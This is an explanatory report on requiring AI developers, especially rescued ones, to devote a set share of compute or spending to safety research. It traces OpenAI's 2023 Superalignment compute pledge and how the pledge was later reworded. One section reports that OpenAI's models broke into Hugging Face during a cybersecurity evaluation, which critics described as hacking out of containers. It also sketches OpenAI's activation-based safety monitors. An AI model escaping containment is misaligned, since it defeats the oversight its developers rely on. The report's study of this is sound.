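# Verifying a mandated share of compute or spending for safety research

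## What is a required safety share, and why would a rescuer ask for one?

A required safety share is a rule that an AI developer must devote at least a stated fraction of its computing power or spending to safety research, which is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. A statute could impose such a rule on every developer. It could also be a condition of a rescue. When a developer runs out of money, a government or other party (the rescuer) may offer it cash, credit or guarantees, and can ask for a safety share in return.

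### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes it as the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that form the main input of a frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models). A common unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour. A thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. Because chips differ in power, a count that mixes old and new types needs weights and is given in weighted GPU-hours.

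Gan divides a lab's compute among three uses. The first is serving customers, which means running trained models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and looks for better methods. The third is safety research, which includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. Running a trained model is called inference. Labs also run their own models to help with AI research, so compute recorded as inference was not necessarily used for paying customers.

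All three uses draw on the same chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its registration statement for investors and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both statements. Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that compute is scarce. In April, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several labs feared they had bought too little compute. In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply.

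This may not hold for a failing developer. If its customers have left, some of its chips sit idle, and using them for safety research displaces no other work. If it has lost leased chips because it could not pay for them, each remaining hour of chip time is more valuable than before.

Where chips are scarce, extra safety compute has to come from either serving customers or capability research, and a safety share alone does not determine which. Gan's model treats these as two sources with different drawbacks. If the compute comes from serving customers, capability research keeps its pace but the lab has less to sell. If it comes from capability research, customers keep today's service but wait longer for better models. A rescuer that has lent money has an interest in both uses, because the developer repays the loan out of sales and next year's sales depend on next year's model.

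### A fraction with three things to settle

Write S for safety compute or safety spending, B for the total that serves as the base, and T for the period that both figures cover. The safety share is

$$s = \frac{S}{B} \quad \text{over the period } T.$$

A floor is a required minimum f, and the developer complies when s is at least f. The calculation is simple, but the rescuer must first decide what counts toward S and B, and who checks.

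An example shows how much the safety share depends on the first two. In Gan's reference case, capability research takes half of the compute, customers take 45 percent and safety research gets the remaining 5 percent. These are modeling assumptions, not measurements of any lab. Suppose a developer splits 100 million GPU-hours this way in a quarter. Its safety share is 5 percent of all compute, but 9.1 percent of AI research compute, which leaves out the 45 million hours spent on customers. Now suppose the developer reclassifies another 5 million hours from capability research to safety research, arguing that the work serves both purposes, without changing the work itself. The two figures double to 10 and 18.2 percent.

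The measurement period can matter as much. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, and Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels for one week. That week may not have been typical. Under a binding rule, a developer that knew in advance which week would count could choose what to run that week.

A rescuer checking the share will always know less about the developer's workloads than the developer does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, has proposed terms for public support to the industry. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* argues that a company's own attestation should never satisfy a condition. It calls for independent data instead, such as unemployment-insurance wage records to test a claim about jobs. Safety compute has no equally convenient outside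 record. Gan observes that cloud providers can see whether a workload trains a model or runs one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.

### Why a share appeals to a rescuer

A required safety share is attractive partly because it is a number. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States, calls rules on compute allocation appealing because they are "quantitative and verifiable". It includes a floor for safety compute, but also acknowledges that a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research. The number of chips is therefore easier to verify than the purpose of the work.

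A required share also changes with the size of the firm. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, the company spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. A fixed commitment of $139 million a quarter would have fallen from 10 percent of that spending to 2.5 percent, while a 10 percent share would have quadrupled in dollars without anyone renegotiating the contract. The obligation also shrinks if the developer does, which matters more in a rescue. This spares a weak firm a fixed bill it cannot pay, but it may leave very little safety research in absolute terms.

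The third attraction is that the rescuer does not have to direct the research. Officials at a finance ministry are badly placed to choose between two lines of interpretability work, and with a required share they don't have to. To enforce the share, someone has to see how the developer classifies its compute and what safety research it publishes. That is a large task, but a more familiar one than assessing the hazard itself, which would be necessary to enforce a ceiling on risk, another of the rules that Gan studies.

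The drawback is that the rescuer gets no guarantee of results. In Gan's analysis, a rule on allocation fixes the split of compute, but the level of risk still depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody has measured.

### What a rescue adds to ordinary regulation

A government that wants a safety floor from every developer needs legal authority over all of them, and usually a new law, whereas a rescuer needs a contract with one firm. The firm has a strong reason to sign, because it may otherwise become insolvent. The difference between needing a law and needing a contract mattered in the United States in late 2026. Six AI and chip companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September, committing to monitoring, internal controls and independent audit, but Gan points out that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.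 In November, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* quoted President Trump's announcement that his administration would not "allow" any "robust regulation" of AI.

Recent public investments show that a contract can set a specific trigger and consequence for a single firm. The news outlet SAN reports in *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* that the US government bought nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and may buy another 5 percent if Intel loses majority control of its chip-manufacturing operations. Funding terms can also let a government recover money it has already paid. AI Now cites a rule under the CHIPS and Science Act, the US subsidy law for chipmaking, that lets the government recover up to the full amount of its assistance from a recipient that does prohibited research or licensing with certain foreign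 entities.

Governments have often used this bargaining power poorly. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* reviews earlier American rescues, in which the limits on executive pay were narrow. The airline rescue of 2001 only barred executives from pay increases for two years. The bank rescue of 2008 prohibited new golden parachute severance packages but let executives collect the ones they already had. The insurer AIG paid more than $165 million in retention bonuses within months of its rescue.

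The railways are an older example. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) reports that Congress supported the transcontinental lines with land grants and 30-year loans from 1862, and in return secured reduced rates for government freight and passengers. It secured nothing comparable for farmers in towns with a single line, who paid whatever the railway could charge. Congress did not create a regulator to deal with the abuses until 1887. A rescuer who wants safety research would therefore do well to write it into the first agreement, while the firm still needs the money.

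A contract, unlike a general law, has the weakness that it binds only the firm that signs it. The AI Futures Project sees it as an advantage of compute rules that they would apply equally to all frontier companies, and a rescue term lacks that advantage. The first developer to run out of money may not have the most dangerous models, and its solvent rivals would remain free to spend their compute as they like.

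### The argument over rescuing AI firms

The present debate began in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure and then withdrew the remark. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company was not seeking a bailout and that "if we get it wrong, that's on us", Tom's Hardware reported. But OpenAI had asked the White House the month before to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI servers and data centres. On 6 November David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" because other firms would replace any that failed (ProgramBusiness, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout*, 2025). Weeks later, the Open Markets Institute notes, he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards."

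The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, opposes any rescue, arguing mainly that technology companies are not banks. Bankruptcy is difficult for a large bank because it would freeze other people's deposits and assets. An AI developer holds no such deposits, so it can use Chapter 11, the American procedure for restructuring a company's debts while it keeps operating. The institute also disputes the comparison with the car industry, since General Motors alone had 242,000 employees in 2008 and OpenAI has roughly 4,000. Some of the report's case relies on a low estimate of what generative AI is worth, which is open to dispute, but the bankruptcy argument holds even if that estimate is wrong.

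A company that goes bankrupt may still have a rescuer, though. According to the report itself, General Motors took more than $17 billion of public money and then filed for bankruptcy. Whoever finances a reorganisation, public or private, can attach terms to the money.

In *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, AI Now argues that a rescue has already begun, through direct investment, tax subsidies and measures such as a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. It wants that support withdrawn and binding conditions placed on whatever remains, but insists that the conditions must never be used to justify new money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer likewise distinguish overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. This matters because covert help often involves no agreement with the firm that could include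 a required safety share. AI Now proposes attaching conditions to tax breaks and faster permits as well.

Opposition widened as markets weakened in the autumn of 2026. *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, published by Common Dreams, described a draft resolution by progressive House members that would have Congress refuse additional funds to firms facing collapse because of stress in the AI market. Horowitz made much the same case from the right in late November in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, citing the sharply rising cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips.

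Others accept public support but disagree about what conditions it should carry. Brookings would require AI infrastructure built with public money to be open to all on fair terms. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, with voting rights and board seats for the government, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Those negotiations concerned shares that OpenAI had offered, and had produced no terms by June 2026. The Decoder also reports that critics worry a government that owns part of an AI company has a direct reason to rescue it later.

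No public rescue or investment through November 2026 appears to have included a safety-share term. The Intel agreement protects chip manufacturing in the United States. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel gives it a veto over plant closures and other major decisions. AI Now's proposed conditions are the most detailed. They cover share buybacks, executive pay, electricity costs, labour standards and monthly reporting, but not safety research. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's pledge in 2023, which no rescuer had asked for, to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to the alignment of superintelligent AI.

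## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

OpenAI made its pledge on 5 July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team, a new group that would research how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Current alignment methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once a model's work became too advanced for people to judge. The company gave itself four years to find better methods and promised compute for that work.

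### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI makes the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, it introduces the team and commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it repeats the 20% figure and says it will dedicate the compute "over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. It calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many teams to contribute.

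The research plan needed a lot of compute. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead a team building an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, which OpenAI would then run on a very large scale. Along the way, the team would train AI systems to help people assess other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and signs of it inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

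OpenAI did not define "secured", which could cover chips already running, chips on order and contracts for data centres that have yet to open. It also did not give the total in chips, GPU-hours or dollars, so nobody outside the company could turn the 20 percent into an amount.

OpenAI also did not disclose how much compute its alignment researchers were using before the promise. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Those researchers were already using some of OpenAI's compute. If that compute counted toward the 20 percent, the amount of new compute was smaller than the headline figure.

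### Refused requests and a dissolved team

The team lasted less than a year. In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

A few days later, Fortune published the fullest early account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on about six people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI managers set a regular compute budget and revised it every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute between revisions. The Superalignment team received far less than 20 percent in the regular budget, and executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president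 of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its allocation. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the team had to compete for compute that OpenAI had publicly promised to its work.

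One of Kahn's sources said management had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with most of it in the last year.

How much compute OpenAI owed the team by the time it closed it depends on the reading. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. At 20 percent a year, the team was due about 17 units in its first ten months and 80 over the four years. At 5 percent a year, it was due about 4 units in ten months and 20 in total. If OpenAI meant to leave most of the work until the fourth year, 1 or 2 units in the first ten months would have been on schedule. The four years do not end until July 2027, so on that last reading the company could have refused nearly every request without breaking its promise.

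Several of Kahn's sources had worked closely with a team that lost an internal fight, so they may have been biased. OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company, and some sources asked for anonymity for that reason. Altman said that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023, and Leike had complained of a shortage under his own name. But their evidence covered only that team, and did not show how much compute other groups at OpenAI were using for safety.

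### A promise to the whole company

OpenAI's later defence relied on that gap. On 22 July 2024 five senators, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii the first signatory, sent Altman twelve questions in a letter posted on the US Senate's website, *Letter to OpenAI* (2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They wanted to know what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, the actual percentage.

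The senators' question was too easy to answer. They asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, which let OpenAI say yes and omit the number. They also paraphrased the pledge, leaving out "secured to date", the four-year period and superintelligence, and asked about AI safety in general.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team's. Altman repeated the point on social media the next day, in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reproduced. This version of the promise differed from the original in its base,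 period and purpose.

| | Base | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | "The next four years" | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | None | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Resources OpenAI "had secured" | Multiple years | Safety efforts across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | None | Safety efforts "across the entire company" |

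Taken literally, Altman's version is more generous than the original in one respect. It promises a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources, which would grow with the company, while the original covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But Altman introduced the sentence with "as we said last july", which suggests that he was restating the old promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described the post as reaffirming a pledge of at least 20 percent for safety measures, which gives readers no reason to suspect that the base had ever been limited.

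The company-wide reading has some support in the original text. OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem rather than to one team, and it wrote that many teams would contribute, "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment". If another group had used a large amount of compute to test whether weak models can supervise strong ones, that work would have counted on any fair reading. Kahn's finding that one team got much less than 20 percent therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise.

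However, "safety efforts across the entire company" could include more kinds of work as well as more teams. The 2023 announcement described the superintelligence alignment effort as additional to OpenAI's work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on dealing with misuse, bias and disinformation. Under the wider definition, all of that work could count. OpenAI was already paying for much of it when it made the pledge, so the wider definition would have raised the reported share without any change in how OpenAI used its compute.

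The broader meaning also matched a change in what OpenAI wanted from its safety work. When Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's resignation in May 2024, they stressed rigorous testing of models under development and put much less emphasis on theoretical approaches to more powerful future models. Reasonable people can prefer that approach, but it is a different research programme from the one OpenAI had promised to fund, and the company adopted it without publishing a revised commitment.

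### One to two percent, on old chips

In April 2026, a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported estimates from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They put its resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's newsletter commentary on the profile, quotes the passage. Tech Brew reported the same figures from the same article, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

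The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that the profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The estimate of 1 to 2 percent has less support, since the quoted passage attributes it to four people and mentions no usage record. Some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn two years earlier. Still, the figure is specific and fits what Kahn's sources described.

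It's less clear what the figure is a percentage of. "The company's compute" could mean the total at the time, which was probably larger than the total in July 2023. But for 2 percent of the later total to equal 20 percent of the 2023 amount, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold in ten months. For it to equal 5 percent of the 2023 amount, compute would have had to grow two and a half times. The four accounts are therefore very hard to reconcile with 20 percent a year, and less hard to reconcile with 5 percent a year.

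The complaint about hardware matters because a team's share of computing power can be much smaller than its share of chips. If a developer gives a fifth of its chips to safety research, and each of those chips is a third as fast as the others, safety research gets only 7.7 percent of the fleet's computing power. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for activities that made money. OpenAI disputes this. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the 1 to 2 percent already accounts for the slower chips. If it doesn't, the team's effective share was even lower.

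The New Yorker also reported that Leike called the new team "a pretty effective retention tool" and that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. According to the magazine, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortfall, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that account is right, a senior executive considered the pledge unrealistic before OpenAI assured the senators that it was keeping it.

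By 2026 the definition of safety work had loosened further. Tech Brew reported that Altman told the magazine OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a comparable disaster), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

### A different 20 percent in 2026

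OpenAI's position changed that summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It kept the largest planned run on hold. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models. He did not say how much in the remarks that thezvi quotes.

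OpenAI did estimate the overhead of the monitoring, at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more advanced model that was unreleased at the time, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools.

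OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute is easy to confuse with the compute overhead of its safety monitoring, which is also about 20 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, used the figure only for the overhead. Xataka's Spanish-language article *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explained that OpenAI was not claiming to give 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, but the article's own headline said AI companies were devoting 20 percent of their resources to the problem.

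A monitoring overhead of 20 percent can't produce a safety share of 20 percent. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, and 25 of them go to inference that it has to monitor. Monitoring adds 5 units, which is 4.8 percent of the new total of 105. Even if all 100 units were monitored inference, monitoring would add only 20 units, or 16.7 percent of the new total of 120.

Monitoring clearly counts as a safety effort in the sense of Altman's 2024 post. The case for counting it toward a safety share is weaker under the 2023 wording, because monitoring protects the company from its current models and may teach researchers little about aligning better ones. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, saw the pause as self-interest, since no company wants the legal liability of training models that hack their way out of their containers. A similar argument applies to the monitors,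 which OpenAI would need even if it had never promised a safety share. In thezvi's view, the measures were too great a sacrifice to dismiss as empty talk, although outsiders could not verify their effect.

### The terms that were missing

OpenAI and its critics could not settle their argument from the text of the pledge. A rescuer could avoid the same dispute by specifying seven things that OpenAI left vague or omitted.

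The base, meaning the total compute from which the 20 percent would be taken, was the closest to being settled, because "secured to date" at least fixed a date. Settling it would also have required a published total, a rule for counting chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, and a safeguard against later paraphrases that dropped the date.

The promise needed a schedule, because with only an end date OpenAI could always claim that the compute was still to come. The company already revised its compute budget every quarter, so a quarterly minimum would have fitted its routine and exposed a shortfall by the autumn of 2023.

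If OpenAI had named a recipient, someone would have had the right to claim the chips. Leike's team could only request them from executives who had other uses for the same hardware. If OpenAI had intended the compute for several teams, it could have listed each team and the amount it would get.

The promise needed to account for hardware quality, either by weighting compute by chip speed or, more simply, by requiring that safety researchers get the same mix of old and new chips as everyone else. Otherwise a developer can comply by giving safety researchers whatever equipment its product teams no longer want.

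The definition of safety had to specify whether work on current products counts, and whether running a safeguard counts as research. OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly did this by separating superintelligence alignment from the company's other safety work, but nothing prevented OpenAI from dropping the distinction a year later.

If OpenAI had reported how much compute it gave to safety research, the public would have learned of the shortfall from figures rather than from anonymous sources who feared losing their jobs or shares. The senators made the only formal inquiry, and OpenAI reassured them without giving a number. Anthropic's later estimate of its own research compute is rough, but it shows that a developer can at least publish a figure.

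The pledge also carried no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI lost several safety researchers and some of its reputation, but it owed nobody the missing compute and did not have to make it up later. A rescuer has more leverage because it can withhold the next instalment of its money until the developer has delivered the chips.

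## What should the share be a share of?

OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had "secured to date". A rescuer could instead base the share on all compute, AI research compute, compute added since the rescue, total spending or research spending. When a lab grows, shrinks or moves work around, the required amount changes very differently depending on the base.

The lab in the earlier example uses 45 units of compute for customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety research. Safety research therefore gets 5 percent of all compute, or 9.1 percent of AI research compute. A rescuer could write either percentage into the contract, and both would require the same 5 units on the first day but different amounts later.

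### All compute

Total compute is the easiest base to check, because nobody has to decide what any chip is for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes "compute accounting", where a cloud provider estimates how much compute a customer has used without classifying the workloads. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a verifier could compare the totals they report with their providers' records.

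Without those records, outside estimates are too rough to enforce a floor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates developers' compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing power. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The 90 percent interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so 5 percent of its compute could be from 63,000 to 109,000 H100-equivalents.

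A lab can shrink this base by letting a cloud partner serve its customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that when a partner sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for that compute and booked only 20 percent of the revenue. Including or excluding this partner-run compute can change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. If the example lab moved 20 of its 45 customer units to a partner on OpenAI's old terms, its total would fall to 80 and its safety share would rise to 6.25 percent, with no extra safety research.

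The boundary is even less clear for a lab inside a larger company, which matters if a technology firm rescues the lab by absorbing it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, while the rest is split between DeepMind and other uses such as recommendation systems. A parent company could raise the lab's reported safety share by moving capability research to another division.

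If the base is all compute, the floor also rises and falls with customer demand. If the example lab doubles its customer compute to 90 units, its total is 145 and a 5 percent floor rises from 5 units to 7.25, even though it does no more capability research. If customer compute instead falls to 15 units, the total is 70 and the floor drops to 3.5. The lab could then cut safety research by 30 percent without cutting capability research.

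Counting the chips a lab pays for, whether or not it uses them, can limit that drop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of use. A lab with such contracts would still be paying for 100 units after its customers left, including 30 idle ones, so it would still owe 5 units to safety research.

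### AI research compute

This base compares safety research with capability research and excludes compute used to serve customers. If the example lab loses customers and moves 30 units from serving them to research, its research compute grows from 55 to 85 units. A floor of 9.1 percent of research compute then requires 7.7 units for safety. A floor of 5 percent of all compute would still require only 5 units, even though capability research could have grown by 60 percent.

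Labs devote different fractions of their compute to research, so a percentage set for one lab can't simply be copied to another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that research took a larger share in 2024. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent at least 66 percent of its compute bill on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 percent on serving paying customers. Five percent of all compute is therefore 10 percent of research compute at a lab with an even split, but at most 7.6 percent at a lab with Anthropic's split.

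A lab could book its researchers' use of coding agents as inference, because the agents run the lab's trained models, and so leave this work out of the base. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute costs between training, research and serving. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If 10 of the example lab's 50 capability units went to such agents, excluding those units would raise its safety share from 9.1 to 11.1 percent. The contract should count inference for research as research compute.

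A base of "training compute" would be much worse, because a lab could count only the final run that produces each released model. Epoch AI finds that these runs use a small fraction of research compute. Its median estimate for the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding the company's video models, is about 12 percent, close to OpenAI's ratio. At that rate, the example lab's final runs would use 6 units. Adding the 5 safety units would make the base 11 units and the reported safety share 45 percent.

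Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose rules against this kind of narrow counting. They would count everything a developer spends upstream of the final system, including data preparation and any "teacher" model whose outputs it uses to train another. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. They would also treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so a rescued lab could not shrink its base by moving capability research into a joint venture.

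Casper and colleagues wrote these rules for laws that apply above a threshold of cost or compute, where a developer always wants a lower count. Under a safety share, it wants a low base and a high figure for safety. This means changing their rule that would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, which is meant to keep a threshold from discouraging that work. If the example lab excluded safety research from the base in the same way, it would divide 5 by 50 and report 10 percent instead of 9.1. Their proposal for an itemised report needs no change. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate, so that an auditor could check the figures.

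### Compute held on a fixed date

A lab can't shrink a base fixed at a past date, but growth can make the required amount trivial. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, puts OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is 0.04 GW, about 2 percent of the 2025 figure. The share falls even further when measured in H100-equivalents, because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

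| Year-end | OpenAI's power | 20% of 2023 power, as a share of that year's | Epoch AI's median estimate of H100-equivalents | 20% of the 2023 estimate, as a share of that year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

OpenAI's base in July 2023 could have been smaller or larger than these year-end figures imply, depending on what it meant by "secured". But tripling each year is far slower than the tenfold growth in ten months that would have made the Superalignment team's reported 1 to 2 percent consistent with the promised 20 percent.

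The size of the base can vary many times over depending on how the contract defines "held" or "secured". If it counted only chips that the lab owned, OpenAI's base would be close to zero. Including every signed compute deal could make a lab's base far larger than its current spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, but its minimum purchase commitments reached about $265.6 billion by the end of June, up from $55 billion six months earlier. A lab that knows the measurement date in advance could also shrink its base by letting short leases lapse just before that date and renewing them afterwards.

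A share of a fixed base becomes more demanding if the lab shrinks. If the example lab owes 5 units and then loses half its chips, those units rise from 5 to 10 percent of its compute. This protects safety research when managers have the strongest reason to cut it, but it also leaves the lab with less compute for earning the money to repay its rescuer.

### Compute added since the rescue

A rescuer whose money pays for new chips may want a share of those chips to go to safety research. Suppose the example lab adds 40 units and must give 20 percent of them, or 8 units, to safety research. If it also keeps its original 5 safety units, safety research gets 13 of 140 units, or 9.3 percent. But the lab could move the original 5 to capability research and still comply, leaving safety research with 8 of 140, or 5.7 percent.

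If the share applies only to added compute, the contract also has to define whether replacements count. A lab that gives up 30 old units and rents 30 new ones has added 30 or none, depending on the definition. Added compute can also take years to arrive. Anthropic has agreed to buy some of Google's AI chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and a share of that compute would do nothing for safety research in 2027. A rescued lab that only shrinks would owe nothing, because it adds no compute.

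The table below gives the minimum safety compute, in units, that the example lab would owe under each of four floors, assuming the contract counts only chips the lab keeps.

| What happens to the lab | 5% of all compute | 9.1% of research compute | 5% of the 100 units held at the rescue | 5% of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every use doubles | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Customer compute falls by 30 and research takes it over | 5 | 7.7 | 5 | 0 |
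| Customer compute falls by 30 and the lab gives up the chips | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The lab halves its research and gives up the chips | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

A rescuer could require a share of research compute or a fixed amount, whichever is larger, because the share works poorly only when the lab cuts research and the fixed amount only when the lab grows. The example lab would then owe 10, 7.7, 5 and 5 units in the four cases. Total compute would still be useful as a check, because research and customer compute should add up to what the cloud providers billed.

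### Total spending and research spending

Spending covers things that compute leaves out, such as researchers' pay, and companies already keep audited accounts of it. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure. At that ratio, the example lab's 100 units of compute would be part of a budget of about 173, and its 5 units of safety compute would be 2.9 percent of spending, before counting safety researchers' pay.

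The contract would have to specify which costs count. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, almost $3 billion below the figure in the filing. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI started from a measure of losses that leaves out depreciation and some other costs.

Accounting charges can distort the base much more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. Anthropic had become more valuable, and accounting rules record the investors' gain as the company's loss. Its operating expenses were about $17 billion, so a 5 percent floor would be about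 $850 million, or $4.5 billion with the charge included. A failing firm's valuation would probably fall, and the same rules would record a gain, which could shrink the base just as the rescue began. Operating expenses are a safer base than any total that includes such charges.

A floor set as a share of total spending also depends on costs that have little to do with research. Anthropic's sales and marketing costs rose about sixteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its research and development costs rose about fivefold. If a rescued firm cut its sales budget, the minimum it had to spend on safety research would fall too.

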